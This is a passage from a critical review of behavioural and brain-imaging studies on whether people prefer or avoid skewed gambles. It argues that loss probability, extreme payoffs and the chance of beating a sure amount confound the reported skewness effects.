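| 1.69 | 4.65 | 10 | 171 | 782 | 30% |
| 2.67 | 8.11 | 2 | 235 | 860 | 10% |

No prize is negative, so the chance of losing money is zero in every condition. Every other rival variable in the table changes between conditions. As skewness rose, someone who wanted the best chance of beating the safe gamble would take fewer risks, while someone who looked at the best or worst prize would take more. The display also changes, from ten bars of different heights to nine identical bars and one tall one.

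Some of this was unavoidable. Once Åstebro and colleagues had chosen a skewness of 2.67, the maximum for ten equally likely prizes, the mean and variance determined every amount. The condition with a skewness of 1.69 allowed more choice of amounts, but they chose them to meet the targets for mean, variance and skewness and did not try to match the rival properties.

They also missed some of those targets, which they attribute to having only ten prizes to adjust. In the first row of the intermediate condition, the risky gamble has a skewness of 2.05 and about 40% less variance than intended. In the ninth row of the zero-skewness condition, the risky gamble's variance is 1.4 times the target. In the tenth row, the risky gamble pays a certain 485 in one condition and has a variance of about 15,400 in the other two. This mismatch is harmless because the safe option pays 300 and the risky gamble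 always pays at least 400, so anyone who prefers more money will choose the risky gamble.

### Three outcomes with variance and skewness crossed

For their 2021 experiment, Bougherara and colleagues combined four levels of skewness with two levels of variance. They started with two shapes of gamble, each with three outcomes, added the mirror image of each, and used all four at full and half scale. Every gamble has a mean of €2.50 and a kurtosis of 1.174, and skewness is exactly uncorrelated with variance. The payoffs below, in euros, have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, in that order.

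| Skewness | High-variance payoffs | Loss probability | Low-variance payoffs | Loss probability | Chance of more than the mean | Rarest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.397 | 6.83, −4.28, 7.98 | 40% | 4.66, −0.89, 5.24 | 40% | 60% | Best |
| −0.105 | 7.96, −2.26, −5.74 | 50% | 5.23, 0.12, −1.62 | 10% | 50% | Worst |
| +0.105 | −2.96, 7.26, 10.74 | 50% | −0.23, 4.88, 6.62 | 50% | 50% | Best |
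| +0.397 | −1.83, 9.28, −2.98 | 60% | 0.34, 5.89, −0.24 | 10% | 40% | Worst |

The correlation between skewness and loss probability is 0.01 over all eight gambles, but 0.97 among the high-variance gambles and −0.37 among the low-variance ones. A small change in what participants count as a loss would also change the overall correlation. If they counted anything below €0.35 as a loss, the low-variance gambles would have the same loss probabilities as the high-variance ones, and the overall correlation would be 0.97. If they included the €6 they received to cover losses, none of the gambles could produce a loss.

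The chance of getting more than the mean correlates at −0.97 with skewness at both levels of variance. The extreme payoffs are less of a problem, correlating at 0.61 with skewness at each level.

The position of the rarest payoff may matter more than any of these. Moving from a skewness of −0.397 to −0.105, or from +0.105 to +0.397, turns the 10% payoff from the best into the worst. A person who gives too much weight to a 10% chance would therefore dislike both moves and appear to avoid skewness. Moving from −0.105 to +0.105 has the opposite effect. Bougherara and colleagues noticed that choices followed this pattern and suggested that participants may have overweighted the rarest payoff.

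Holding kurtosis at 1.174 also kept the range of skewness narrow. Kurtosis is at least the square of skewness plus one, so skewness could not have gone beyond ±0.42. The gambles with skewness of ±0.397 are close to that limit and are almost two-outcome gambles. For example, the most skewed high-variance gamble has a 60% chance of losing either €1.83 or €2.98 and a 40% chance of winning €9.28.

In a 2022 study, Bougherara and colleagues raised kurtosis to 2, which allowed them to use skewness levels of −0.8, 0 and +0.8. They also raised the mean to €75 and made every payoff a gain, to exclude an aversion to losses. No payoff had a probability below 25%. With the lower of their two variances, the gambles were as follows:

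| Skewness | Payoffs (probabilities) | Chance of less than €75 | Chance of more than €75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 42 (25%), 75 (25%), 92 (50%) | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 46 (25%), 75 (50%), 104 (25%) | 25% | 25% |
| +0.8 | 58 (50%), 75 (25%), 108 (25%) | 50% | 25% |

The redesign removed the chance of losing money as an alternative explanation for responses to skewness and left less room for probability weighting, but it tied skewness more closely to the extreme payoffs. The best and worst payoffs now both rise with skewness, with correlations of about 0.96 at each level of variance, compared with 0.61 in the 2021 set. The chances of finishing above and below €75 still vary. If responses to skewness differ between the two studies, these changes could be part of the reason, along with the higher stakes and the more varied group of participants.

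## What choice experiments show when loss probability competes with skewness

In 2022, Bougherara and colleagues removed every possible loss from their gambles, so they could not test how much loss probability matters when losses are possible. Zeisberger tested this by giving the more skewed gamble the higher chance of a loss.

### Four equally likely payoffs

In the main task, 141 students chose between two gambles, each with four equally likely payoffs in euros. Zeisberger calls the gamble with a 25% chance of a loss LOW and the one with a 75% chance HIGH. HIGH has a higher mean and skewness, and its best and worst payoffs are both better than LOW's. The standard deviations are almost equal, at 34.32 and 34.22. (The paper's table labels these figures as variances, but the variances are about 1,178 and 1,171.) Even so, 68.8% of the students chose LOW.

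The students also faced two tasks in which small changes to the middle payoffs gave both gambles the same chance of a loss. In cells with two values, the value for LOW comes first.

| LOW | HIGH | Mean | Skewness | Loss probability | Chose LOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45, 0.5, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.5, 56 | 2.13, 3.63 | 0.12, 0.38 | 25%, 75% | 68.8% |
| −45, −1, −0.5, 52 | −40, −2, −6, 56 | 1.38, 2.00 | 0.18, 0.50 | 75% in both | 41.8% |
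| −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.5, 1, 56 | 3.75, 4.38 | −0.02, 0.31 | 25% in both | 51.1% |

Loss probability seems to explain most of the drop in support for LOW. The change in means should have made LOW more popular, because HIGH's advantage in the mean shrank from 1.50 to about 0.63. HIGH's advantage in skewness grew only slightly.

There is little sign of a taste for skewness either. When loss probabilities were equal, HIGH still had a higher mean, higher skewness and higher payoffs at both extremes, but only 58.2% and 48.9% of students chose it. A skewness difference of about 0.3 may be too small to matter much.

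Zeisberger also considers cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, weigh losses more heavily, become less sensitive as amounts grow, and distort probabilities. With the usual parameters, the theory predicts that people will choose HIGH in the main task. It can predict LOW if sensitivity falls very quickly, with the value of a gain of x growing like x^0.6 instead of the usual x^0.88.

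Zeisberger writes that a person with an exponent of 0.6 would choose LOW in all three tasks, but in his table HIGH has the higher value in the third (−2.56 against −2.77). This version of the theory therefore predicts the drop in support for LOW in that task. Only the second task counts against it, because far fewer students chose LOW there than in the main task, even though the theory gives LOW a bigger lead (0.44 instead of 0.26).

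Zeisberger prefers a model by Diecidue and van de Ven, which adds a bonus for the total probability of a gain and subtracts a penalty for the total probability of a loss. In this model, the value of money jumps at the reference point, so even a one-cent loss carries a fixed penalty.

### Repeated decisions and investments

Five more experiments used smaller payoffs with the same pattern.

| Task | Told the payoffs? | Result |
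|---|---|---|
| Choose one gamble, 50 rounds | Yes | 74% chose LOW in the first ten rounds, 73% in the last ten |
| Choose one gamble, 50 rounds | No | 53% chose LOW in the first ten rounds, 62% in the last ten |
| Divide money between both, 25 rounds | No | LOW's share rose from 50% in the first round to 55% in the last ten |
| Invest in the only gamble on offer, 25 rounds | Yes | In the last ten rounds, people invested 68% of their money in LOW or 39% in HIGH |
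| Invest in the only gamble on offer, 25 rounds | No | In the last ten rounds, people invested 44% in LOW or 27% in HIGH |

The evidence is weakest in the second and third rows, where the p-values are 0.057 and 0.078. The investment results are much clearer, and the result in the fourth row replicated when Zeisberger repeated the experiment with graphs and with stated means and standard deviations.

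Mistaken beliefs may explain part of the investment result. A week later, Zeisberger asked participants how much they would expect to have after investing everything in all 25 rounds. The median answers were 24.5 Swiss francs for LOW and 23.0 for HIGH, but the correct answers were 22.0 and 29.9. Someone who thought LOW paid more had a reason to invest in it even if they had no special dislike of losses.

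Zeisberger reports skewness values of −0.21 and 1.30 for this experiment, but these include a correction meant for small samples. The gambles' actual skewness is −0.12 and 0.75. The skewness of four equally likely payoffs cannot exceed 1.15, so a value of 1.30 would be impossible.

Zeisberger reports that Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) found no evidence of an aversion to loss probability, even for complicated gambles, when they asked people for certainty equivalents (the sure amounts that people consider as good as a gamble). Each participant in Zeisberger's investment experiments saw just one gamble, which suggests that people can notice loss probability without comparing two gambles side by side.

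### How professionals rate skewed returns

Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What drives risk perception?*, showed nine histograms of annual investment returns to 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. The mean return was always 6%, while standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis varied. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how risky each investment seemed and how likely they would be to invest in it. Their pay did not depend on their answers.

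Of these three properties, only skewness systematically changed the professionals' perception of risk. Doubling the standard deviation had no detectable effect. But both the professionals and laypeople rated positively skewed returns as riskier than symmetric ones, and negatively skewed returns as less risky.

Loss probability rose with skewness in these histograms. Holzmeister and colleagues simulated the returns from Pearson distributions, whose first four moments determine the whole distribution, including its loss probability. Loss probabilities calculated from these moments correlate with skewness at roughly 0.7 across the nine distributions, and 0.9 across the six with a kurtosis of 3. The correlations in the histograms themselves will differ slightly because each histogram used only 200 simulated returns.

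The table shows the calculated loss probabilities and the professionals' ratings. The ratings are calculated from the published regression coefficients, and a rating of zero is a participant's own average. The three values in each cell are for skewness of −1, 0 and +1.

| Standard deviation, kurtosis | Loss probability | Perceived risk | Willingness to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, 3 | 30%, 35%, 49% | −0.30, −0.04, +0.38 | +0.46, +0.04, −0.36 |
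| 32%, 3 | 34%, 43%, 55% | −0.26, 0.00, +0.48 | +0.24, −0.31, −0.64 |
| 16%, 10.8 | 30%, 32%, 35% | −0.06, −0.08, −0.12 | +0.14, +0.24, +0.22 |

(One sentence in the paper says that people were more willing to invest when returns were positively skewed. The coefficients show the opposite at a kurtosis of 3.)

The distributions with a kurtosis of 10.8 best separate the two explanations. Their skewness varies as much as in the other rows, but their loss probability varies by only about 5 percentage points, and perceived risk barely changes. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that people perceive skewness mainly through loss probability. This conclusion is probably right, but the skewness of these histograms comes largely from a few short bars far from the centre, which participants may have overlooked.

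Loss probability predicted the ratings best of the nine more complex risk measures that the paper tests, which include the largest loss and the value under cumulative prospect theory. It explained 84.8% of the variation in professionals' perceived risk and 98.0% of the variation in their willingness to invest. These percentages are less impressive than they look because they describe nine average ratings. Individual ratings varied far more, and all the moments together explained less than 10% of that variation.

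### Experiments that disagree about the direction

Åstebro and colleagues found that people took more risk as skewness rose. At low stakes, participants chose the safe gamble in an average of 3.90 of the ten rows when the risky gambles were symmetric. The average fell to 3.44 when the risky gambles' skewness was 1.69 and to 3.18 when it was 2.67. Multiplying the stakes by 20 raised the average by about half a safe choice, and students and executives responded similarly to skewness.

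Aversion to losses cannot explain this. No prize was negative, and in the fifth row of the earlier table, the chance of getting less than the safe gamble's mean rose with skewness.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster obtained a similar result from 62 participants who chose between a two-outcome gamble and its mean paid for certain. When the mean was 30, the least skewed gamble paid 37.5 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise, and the most skewed paid 135 with probability 2% and 27.85 otherwise. Skewness rose from −1.5 to 6.9 while variance stayed constant, and the chance of getting less than the certain amount rose from 20% to 98%. Participants still chose the gamble more often as skewness rose, by about 10 percentage points per unit of skewness.

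The best and worst payoffs also rose, so participants may have responded to either one. Bougherara and colleagues report that in Grossman and Eckel's data, the effect of skewness on risk taking reversed after controlling for the largest gain.

Payoff levels, as well as skewness, influenced choices in Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's experiment. Adding 20 to every payoff, including the sure amount, raised the share choosing the gamble by 14.5 percentage points. At a skewness of 1.5, the share rose from a minority to a large majority.

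Bougherara and colleagues, by contrast, describe most of the 210 participants in their 2021 experiment as avoiding skewness. They measured certainty equivalents for the eight gambles in the previous section's table. The table below lists each gamble's average certainty equivalent and loss probability.

| Skewness | Rarest payoff | Higher variance | Lower variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.397 | Best | 40%, €3.28 | 40%, €2.82 |
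| −0.105 | Worst | 50%, €2.39 | 10%, €2.48 |
| +0.105 | Best | 50%, €4.03 | 50%, €3.36 |
| +0.397 | Worst | 60%, €2.95 | 10%, €2.42 |

Among gambles skewed in the same direction, participants valued the one with higher skewness less. But their valuations rose sharply, by €1.64 and €0.88, when skewness went from −0.105 to +0.105, so they were not simply avoiding skewness. A statistical model that sorted participants into two groups classed more of them as indifferent to skewness (117) than as disliking it (93).

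Loss probability doesn't fit the values any better. At the lower variance, participants put the highest value on a gamble with a 50% chance of a loss and the lowest on one with a 10% chance of a loss. The position of the rarest payoff does fit. At each level of variance, participants valued both gambles whose 10% payoff was the best more highly than both gambles whose 10% payoff was the worst.

How participants stated their values may have contributed. They chose between each gamble and a list of sure amounts, which ran from the gamble's worst payoff to its best in 50-cent steps. People who tended to switch between the gamble and the sure amount near the middle of the list would value the higher-variance gambles with skewness of +0.105 and −0.105 at about €3.89 and €1.11, although the gambles have equal means. That habit alone predicts the right order in nine of the twelve comparisons between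 gambles of equal variance.

### Probability weighting

Åstebro and colleagues attribute their result to probability weighting. This could still occur when all ten prizes had the same probability, because in the standard rank-dependent model the weight on a prize depends on how it ranks against the others. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a sure 22 and an equal chance of 50, 10 or 0, which averages 20. If the person weights the three prizes at 41%, 17% and 41%, the gamble seems worth 22.4.

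They estimated that executives generally overweighted the better prizes, while students tended to overweight both extremes. They found no evidence that people enjoyed risk for its own sake. However, they did not fit a competing model with a separate term for skewness, so their estimates show that weighting can account for the choices, but not that it does so better than a taste for skewness.

Bougherara and colleagues measured probability weighting using 60 separate choices by the same people. On average, participants gave somewhat too much weight to small probabilities. But the rank-dependent model does not reproduce the values in the table when it uses these average estimates. Its values for the two positively skewed, higher-variance gambles are within five cents of each other, as are its values for the two negatively skewed ones. The observed gaps were about €1.10 and €0.90, respectively.

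The model fails because each 10% payoff is close to another payoff. The gamble with skewness +0.105 pays 10.74 with probability 10% and 7.26 with probability 40%. Extra weight on 10.74 comes mostly from 7.26, which changes the overall value very little. To match the observed values, people would have to shift weight from the loss to the rare payoff as well. Probability weighting could still explain those values, but not in the form that the study estimated.

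### Salience

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's second experiment left the gambles in each Mao pair unchanged and varied only how their random draws were linked. In one pair, the first gamble paid 135 (64%) or 60 (36%) and had a skewness of −0.6, while the second paid 81 (64%) or 156 (36%) and had a skewness of +0.6.

Under one link, the positively skewed gamble paid 96 more than the other with probability 36% and 54 less with probability 64%. Under the second link, it paid 21 more with probability 72% and 54 less with probability 28%. The second link made the positively skewed gamble twice as likely to pay more than the other, but participants chose it less often. Across three such pairs and 192 participants, its share of choices fell from around 60% by about 13 percentage points. When the pairs were more skewed (±2.7), more than 90% chose the positively skewed gamble under both links.

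All the properties of each gamble stayed the same, including skewness, loss probability, and the best and worst payoffs, so no property of either gamble on its own can explain that shift. Standard forms of prospect theory therefore can't fully explain it. Salience theory predicts the shift because it assumes that people pay the most attention to the largest difference between the two gambles' payoffs. Regret theory, in which people anticipate how they will feel about the option they turned down, makes the same predictions for choices between two gambles. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster think regret is a less plausible explanation because it usually affects decisions only when people expect to learn what they missed.

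However, Zeisberger argues that salience theory predicts the opposite of what most people chose, because the largest payoffs stand out most and are better in HIGH.

### Preferences for the moments themselves

The most direct test of a taste for skewness is whether a model that includes it predicts choices better than rival models. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences?*, ran this test on 37,720 choices from six datasets. They compared a model that scores each gamble based on its mean, variance and third central moment with cumulative prospect theory and expected utility theory.

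The results depended on how people learned about the gambles. When experimenters described gambles with up to three outcomes, prospect theory predicted held-out choices best, and the analysis assigned every participant to it. When people learned about three-outcome gambles by drawing samples, the analysis assigned everyone to the moment model. In the two datasets that compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, it assigned some participants to each model.

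This supports the view that people who learn from experience have preferences over moments, but not that they generally like skewness. In one of the two datasets where the moment model outperformed all the others, an estimated 73% of people liked a higher third moment, while in the other 69% disliked it. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig used the raw third moment instead of skewness, and did not include a model with a separate term for loss probability. Some of the moment model's success could therefore come from people avoiding frequent losses, which Zeisberger also observed when participants learned from experience.

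The analysis also casts doubt on the usual account of probability weighting, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Prospect theory described some or all participants in four datasets, but those participants consistently showed this pattern in only one of them.

### What choices can attribute to skewness

If people mainly avoid payoffs below zero, that would explain much of the disagreement over whether they seek or avoid positive skewness. Participants in the studies by Zeisberger and by Holzmeister and colleagues avoided positive skewness when it came with more frequent losses of money. Participants in the gains-only experiments sought it, even when it made them more likely to end up with less than the safe option. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Bougherara and colleagues' 2021 results do not fit it and the studies differ in many other ways.

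Choices can show that people favour the more skewed gamble in a particular set, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's first experiment shows this clearly for two-outcome gambles. Choices can also rule out individual rival explanations. In that experiment, people chose gambles more often as the gambles became more likely to pay less than the sure amount, which an aversion to falling short of that amount cannot explain.

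None of these experiments varied skewness while holding both loss probability and the extreme payoffs constant, so their results are not enough to attribute the preference to skewness itself. The five-outcome mirror-image pair described earlier would do this, but its skewness of ±0.49 might produce only a weak preference. An experimenter would also need to vary how the two gambles' draws are linked, because a preference that depends on the link is partly a response to the comparison between the gambles. Even a preference that stayed the same however the draws were linked could come from probability weighting.

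## Brain studies that report a skewness code

Between 2011 and 2013, three research groups reported brain activity related to skewness. Most of their experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The researchers calculated the skewness of the gamble on each trial and looked for regions where the signal rose or fell with it.

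Most of the reported activity is in three brain regions. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temple, is often active when people face uncertainty. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, includes the nucleus accumbens and responds to rewards. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain meet.

### Four gambles played repeatedly

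Wu, Bossaerts and Knutson (2011), in *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, scanned 19 people as they played four gambles with dollar payoffs and a mean of zero.

| Gamble | Payoffs (probabilities) | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis | Loss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | −1 (50%), 1 (50%) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| High variance | −2.75 (50%), 2.75 (50%) | 7.56 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
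| Positive skew | −1 (87.5%), 7 (12.5%) | 7 | +2.27 | 6.14 | 87.5% |
| Negative skew | −7 (12.5%), 1 (87.5%) | 7 | −2.27 | 6.14 | 12.5% |

Participants made no choices in the scanner. On each trial they saw a gamble, watched a wheel spin and learned what they had won or lost. Before the outcome appeared, the anterior insula was more active for both skewed gambles than for the high-variance one. The nucleus accumbens was more active for the positively skewed gamble than for any of the other three.

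The skewed gambles form a Mao pair. Across all four gambles, skewness and loss probability have a correlation of exactly 1, so no analysis of these data can separate them. The best payoff explains the accumbens result at least as naturally as skewness does, because the positively skewed gamble can pay 7 and the others can pay at most 2.75.

Insula activity was higher for both positive and negative skewness, so it does not distinguish a rare win from a rare loss. Both skewed gambles also put 7 at stake instead of 2.75, have an outcome with a probability of only 12.5%, and have much higher kurtosis. A response to any of these features, rather than to skewness, would produce the same result.

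After the scan, participants ranked the negatively skewed gamble below the other three but had no clear preference between the positively skewed and high-variance gambles. People whose accumbens responded more strongly to the positively skewed gamble tended to rank it higher (r = 0.53). This links the activity to liking the gamble, but excitement about the $7 prize could also explain the correlation.

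### Three equally likely gains

Burke and Tobler removed several of these problems by using only gains and giving every payoff a probability of one third. Droutman, Bechara and Read (2015) describe the procedure in *Roles of the Different Sub-Regions of the Insular Cortex in Various Phases*. Participants first learned which three payoffs each abstract image stood for. In the scanner they saw only the images, and they learned no outcomes until the end of the session. Differences between the displays, such as the size of a pie-chart segment, therefore could not explain the results.

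| Payoffs | Skewness | Best | Middle | Worst | Chance of less than 35 | Chance of more than 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 49, 51 | −0.70 | 51 | 49 | 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 9, 35, 61 | 0 | 61 | 35 | 9 | 33% | 33% |
| 19, 21, 65 | +0.70 | 65 | 21 | 19 | 67% | 33% |

All three gambles have exactly the same mean (35), variance (450.67) and kurtosis (1.5). Burke and Tobler report a skewness of ±1.72, which is the ±0.70 in the table after a correction meant for small samples.

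One part of the insula became steadily more active as skewness rose, whether or not the participant liked skewness. Another part was more active for both skewed gambles than for the symmetric one. Burke and Tobler conclude that the brain processes the asymmetry of rewards separately from probability and loss.

The steady increase does not establish that the region responds to skewness itself, because skewness fixes all three payoffs in gambles of this kind. In this set, the middle payoff falls linearly as skewness rises, so their correlation is −1. A region that responded to the worst payoff, or to how disappointing the middle one was, would produce the same ordering.

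Because the gambles here have equal kurtosis, the response to both skewed gambles is more informative than in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Rarity cannot explain it either. But each skewed gamble has two payoffs that differ by only 2, which may make it easier to remember as "two about the same and one different". Its best and worst payoffs are also closer together, 46 apart instead of the symmetric gamble's 52.

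Holding the probabilities constant does not completely rule out rank-dependent probability weighting as an explanation. Someone who gives the best and worst payoffs a weight of 40% each and the middle one 20% would value the gambles at 32.2, 35 and 37.8, in order of increasing skewness. Brain activity that followed this distorted value would rise with skewness. However, the insula's response did not depend on people's preferences, which counts against this explanation because people with different weights should respond differently.

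### Sixty gambles with variance and skewness unrelated

Symmonds and colleagues used far more varied gambles in their 2011 study. They showed 60 gambles as pie charts, each with three to nine outcomes. The gambles covered ten levels of variance and six of skewness, and the mean payoff was always close to 130 pence. Each gamble appeared three times, against a sure 90, 120 or 150 pence. The analysis included 23 participants.

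Activity in the right posterior parietal cortex rose with variance. Activity in the left ventral striatum and the anterior insula on both sides rose with positive skewness, and activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose as negative skewness became more extreme. The prefrontal result remained significant after correction for searching the whole brain. The striatal and insular results remained significant after a weaker correction, for searching only regions that earlier studies of risk had identified.

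The reported code consists of separate responses to positive and negative skewness. No region's activity rose across the full range from strongly negative to strongly positive skewness, and none tracked the size of skewness regardless of its sign.

Symmonds and colleagues list every gamble in their supplement, so readers can check which other properties varied. Each row below shows averages over ten gambles.

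| Skewness | Chance of more than 90p | Chance of more than 120p | Chance of more than 150p | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.83 | 75% | 63% | 55% | 192p | 14p |
| −0.50 | 72% | 57% | 48% | 204p | 26p |
| −0.17 | 71% | 55% | 40% | 222p | 28p |
| +0.17 | 70% | 45% | 34% | 224p | 38p |
| +0.50 | 70% | 40% | 28% | 238p | 44p |
| +0.83 | 68% | 31% | 27% | 242p | 60p |

Across the 60 gambles, skewness has a correlation of about 0.6 with the best payoff and 0.6 with the worst, but 0.93 with the midpoint between the two. With both payoffs in a regression, the variance inflation factor for skewness is about 7. Splitting the gambles by the sign of their skewness, as in the brain analysis, reduces the correlation with the midpoint only to about 0.8 in each half.

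This design is much better than the earlier ones, in which no amount of data could have separated the explanations. With 60 gambles, a regression could at least test skewness against the extreme payoffs. However, the analysis that Symmonds and colleagues describe includes variance, skewness and the participant's choice, but not the highest or lowest payoff.

They connect their prefrontal result with earlier findings that the same area responds to the probability of a loss. The published gambles fit that idea only if a loss means something severe. The average chance of getting less than 120p is 29% for the most negatively skewed gambles and 50% for the most positively skewed ones, so a region that responded to this chance would show the opposite of the reported result. The chance of getting almost nothing (20p or less) is 14% for the most negatively skewed gambles and zero for the most positively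 skewed ones, so a region that responded to that chance would produce the reported result.

Striatal activity rose with positive skewness even though 15 of the 23 participants disliked it, which rules out one alternative explanation, that the striatum simply followed how much people liked a gamble. Symmonds and colleagues also searched for activity that followed the overall value of each gamble to each participant, and found none. In the left anterior insula, by contrast, the response to skewness was stronger in people who liked positive skewness more. Burke and Tobler had found no such dependence on preference.

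### A sure amount that favours negative skewness

Wright and colleagues asked 27 participants to choose between a sure £12 and each of 100 four-outcome gambles, which paid between £0 and £24 and each had a mean of £12. Participants also faced loss versions, in which all these amounts, including the sure £12, were losses. They took 61% of the negatively skewed gambles and 29% of the positively skewed ones. Because the gambles had equal means and their variance and skewness were unrelated, this looks like strong evidence that people dislike positive skewness.

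There is a simpler explanation. When the sure amount equals the mean, a negatively skewed gamble usually has the better chance of beating it. The paper does not list the gambles, but the following pair satisfies its rules:

- 0 (10%), 6 (20%), 14 (20%), 16 (50%)
- 8 (50%), 10 (20%), 18 (20%), 24 (10%)

Both gambles have a mean of 12 and a variance of 30.4, but the first has a skewness of −1.09 and the second +1.09. The first has a 70% chance of beating a sure 12, and the second has a 30% chance. Someone who accepts any gamble that will probably beat the sure 12 would take the first and refuse the second, even if they didn't respond to skewness at all.

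Of the 30 negatively skewed gambles published in the 2011 study, 22 have a better than even chance of paying more than their mean, compared with only two of the 30 positively skewed gambles. Across the whole set, the chance of paying more than the mean correlates at −0.81 with skewness.

The loss trials have the same problem. Reversing the sign of every payoff also reverses skewness, and the negatively skewed gambles again tend to beat the sure amount. The second gamble above becomes a 50% chance of losing 8, with smaller chances of losing 10, 18 or 24. It is now negatively skewed and has a 70% chance of beating a sure loss of 12. Wright and colleagues emphasise that skewness had the same effect on gains (67% against 34%) and losses (54% against 23%), but a wish to beat the sure amount would also produce this pattern.

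The researchers addressed rival explanations by comparing models. A model with terms for variance, skewness and the difference between gains and losses predicted 73% of choices. It fitted better than expected utility, prospect theory and cumulative prospect theory, even when the reference point in cumulative prospect theory could take any value. Adding the skewness term lowered the model's Bayesian information criterion from 7,003 to 6,102 (lower is better).

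Symmonds and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2011. Their model with variance and skewness had an Akaike information criterion of 3,431, compared with 3,674 for one with probability weighting (lower is better). Cumulative prospect theory scored worse than the skewness model by nearly as much, but they fixed its reference point at 120p even when the sure amount was 90p or 150p.

These comparisons are good evidence against the versions of prospect theory that the researchers fitted. They do not test for an effect of the chance of beating the sure amount, because none of the models has a term for it. Cumulative prospect theory can treat the sure amount as a reference point, but it has no fixed penalty for falling short of it. The model that Zeisberger favours, by Diecidue and van de Ven, includes such a penalty.

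The 2011 choices could provide a better test. As the table shows, moving from the lowest to the highest skewness halves the chance of beating a sure 120p or 150p, but lowers the chance of beating 90p only from 75% to 68%. People's apparent dislike of positive skewness should therefore nearly disappear at 90p if they want to beat the sure amount, but remain if they dislike skewness itself. The test would be imperfect because participants chose the gamble 85% of the time at 90p, which leaves little room for skewness to change their choices.

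The sure amount cannot be the full explanation, though. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's first experiment also set the sure amount at the mean, and people gambled more often as skewness rose. But their gambles included probabilities as low as 2%, well below Wright and colleagues' minimum. Symmonds and colleagues suggest that distorted estimates of very small probabilities may explain some earlier findings that people like positive skewness. Without such probabilities, people may pay more attention to whether they are likely to come out ahead. An experiment that varied both the smallest probability and the sure amount could test this.

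### The neural result in the same study

Wright and colleagues found no brain activity that followed either signed or absolute skewness. This agrees with the two full-range tests in the 2011 study. It does not directly contradict that study's separate results for positive and negative skewness, because those came from splitting the gambles by sign. But a second experiment from the same group, with more gambles and slightly more participants, still found no region that followed skewness across its full range.

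Their measure may have made such a region harder to find. They used the raw third central moment, which ranged in size from 30 to 317, while variance ranged from 7 to 124. At the lowest variance, even a third moment of 30 gives a standardised skewness of about 1.6, while at the highest variance, a third moment of 317 gives only 0.23. If a region responded to the shape of a gamble regardless of the stakes, its activity would correlate poorly with this measure.

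Skewness did affect activity in the anterior insula and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex through its interaction with choice. The difference in activity between gambling and taking the sure amount was greater for positively skewed gambles. Activity was highest when participants chose a positively skewed gamble, for both gains and losses.

That was also the choice they were least inclined to make. The less often people took positively skewed gambles, the slower they were when they did take one, relative to their sure choices (r = −0.74 between the share taken and the difference in response time). The insular activity could therefore reflect hesitation, difficulty or going against a habit. Gambles that were unattractive for another reason might produce the same activity without any skewness. Wright and colleagues link the insula to choosing the less preferred option, which is closer to this explanation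 than to the idea that the insula calculates skewness.

### How early the signals appear

A brain response that appeared only after people had decided could reflect the decision instead of the gamble, and fMRI is too slow to show the order of events within a second or two. Symmonds and colleagues (2013) therefore used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by neural activity many times a second. Fifteen participants each saw 252 four-outcome gambles with a mean of about £6 and chose between each gamble and a sure £4.50.

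Activity in the left posterior parietal cortex changed with the gamble's variance within 250 milliseconds of its appearance. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded to skewness between 250 and 750 milliseconds, more strongly for negatively skewed gambles. Signals related to the coming choice were strongest between 750 and 1,000 milliseconds, and participants took 2.26 seconds on average to press a button.

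The order makes it less likely that the skewness response is a by-product of choosing. The finding also matches the 2011 study in linking the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex with negative skewness. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because the researchers limited their search to six areas partly because of that earlier result.

Symmonds and colleagues also placed the four amounts at equal distances from the centre of the screen and recorded eye movements in ten participants. The amount of movement was not significantly related to skewness (p = 0.19), although ten people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

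Timing is weak evidence of which property of the gamble the brain had picked up. Half a second might be enough to notice a very low payoff, which takes less work than combining four amounts with four probabilities. Symmonds and colleagues similarly concede that people probably judge the spread of the payoffs quickly instead of calculating variance, and they note that variance was highly correlated with other measures of spread in their gambles.

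The preference for negative skewness was weaker in this study than in the other two. Seven of the 15 participants preferred it, compared with 15 of 23 in 2011, and Wright and colleagues found a large average effect. The sure £4.50 was well below the mean of the gambles. In the 2011 study, the gambles were almost equally likely to beat a sure amount that far below their mean. We would therefore expect a weaker preference if people were trying to beat the sure amount, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

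### Whether the studies found the same thing

The fMRI studies all report the anterior insula, which makes them seem to agree. The details differ considerably.

| Study | Anterior insula | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2011 | More active for both skewed gambles | More active for the positively skewed gamble |
| Burke and Tobler, 2011 | One part rose with skewness, another was more active for both signs | Followed the mean |
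| Symmonds and colleagues, 2011 | Rose with positive skewness only | Rose with positive skewness only |
| Wright and colleagues, 2013 | Depended on skewness and choice together | No activity followed skewness |

Burke and Tobler found that insular activity increases with skewness. Droutman and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that the other two 2011 studies corroborate this finding. Wu and colleagues found more insular activity for negatively skewed gambles than for symmetric ones, the opposite of what a steady increase would produce, and Symmonds and colleagues found an increase only among positively skewed gambles.

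The insula is also a poor place to look for a specific code. Droutman and colleagues describe it as one of the few areas consistently active across thousands of experiments, and they say it plays a part in attention, arousal, uncertainty and the anticipation of losses. An unusual or worrying gamble could activate it for any of these reasons.

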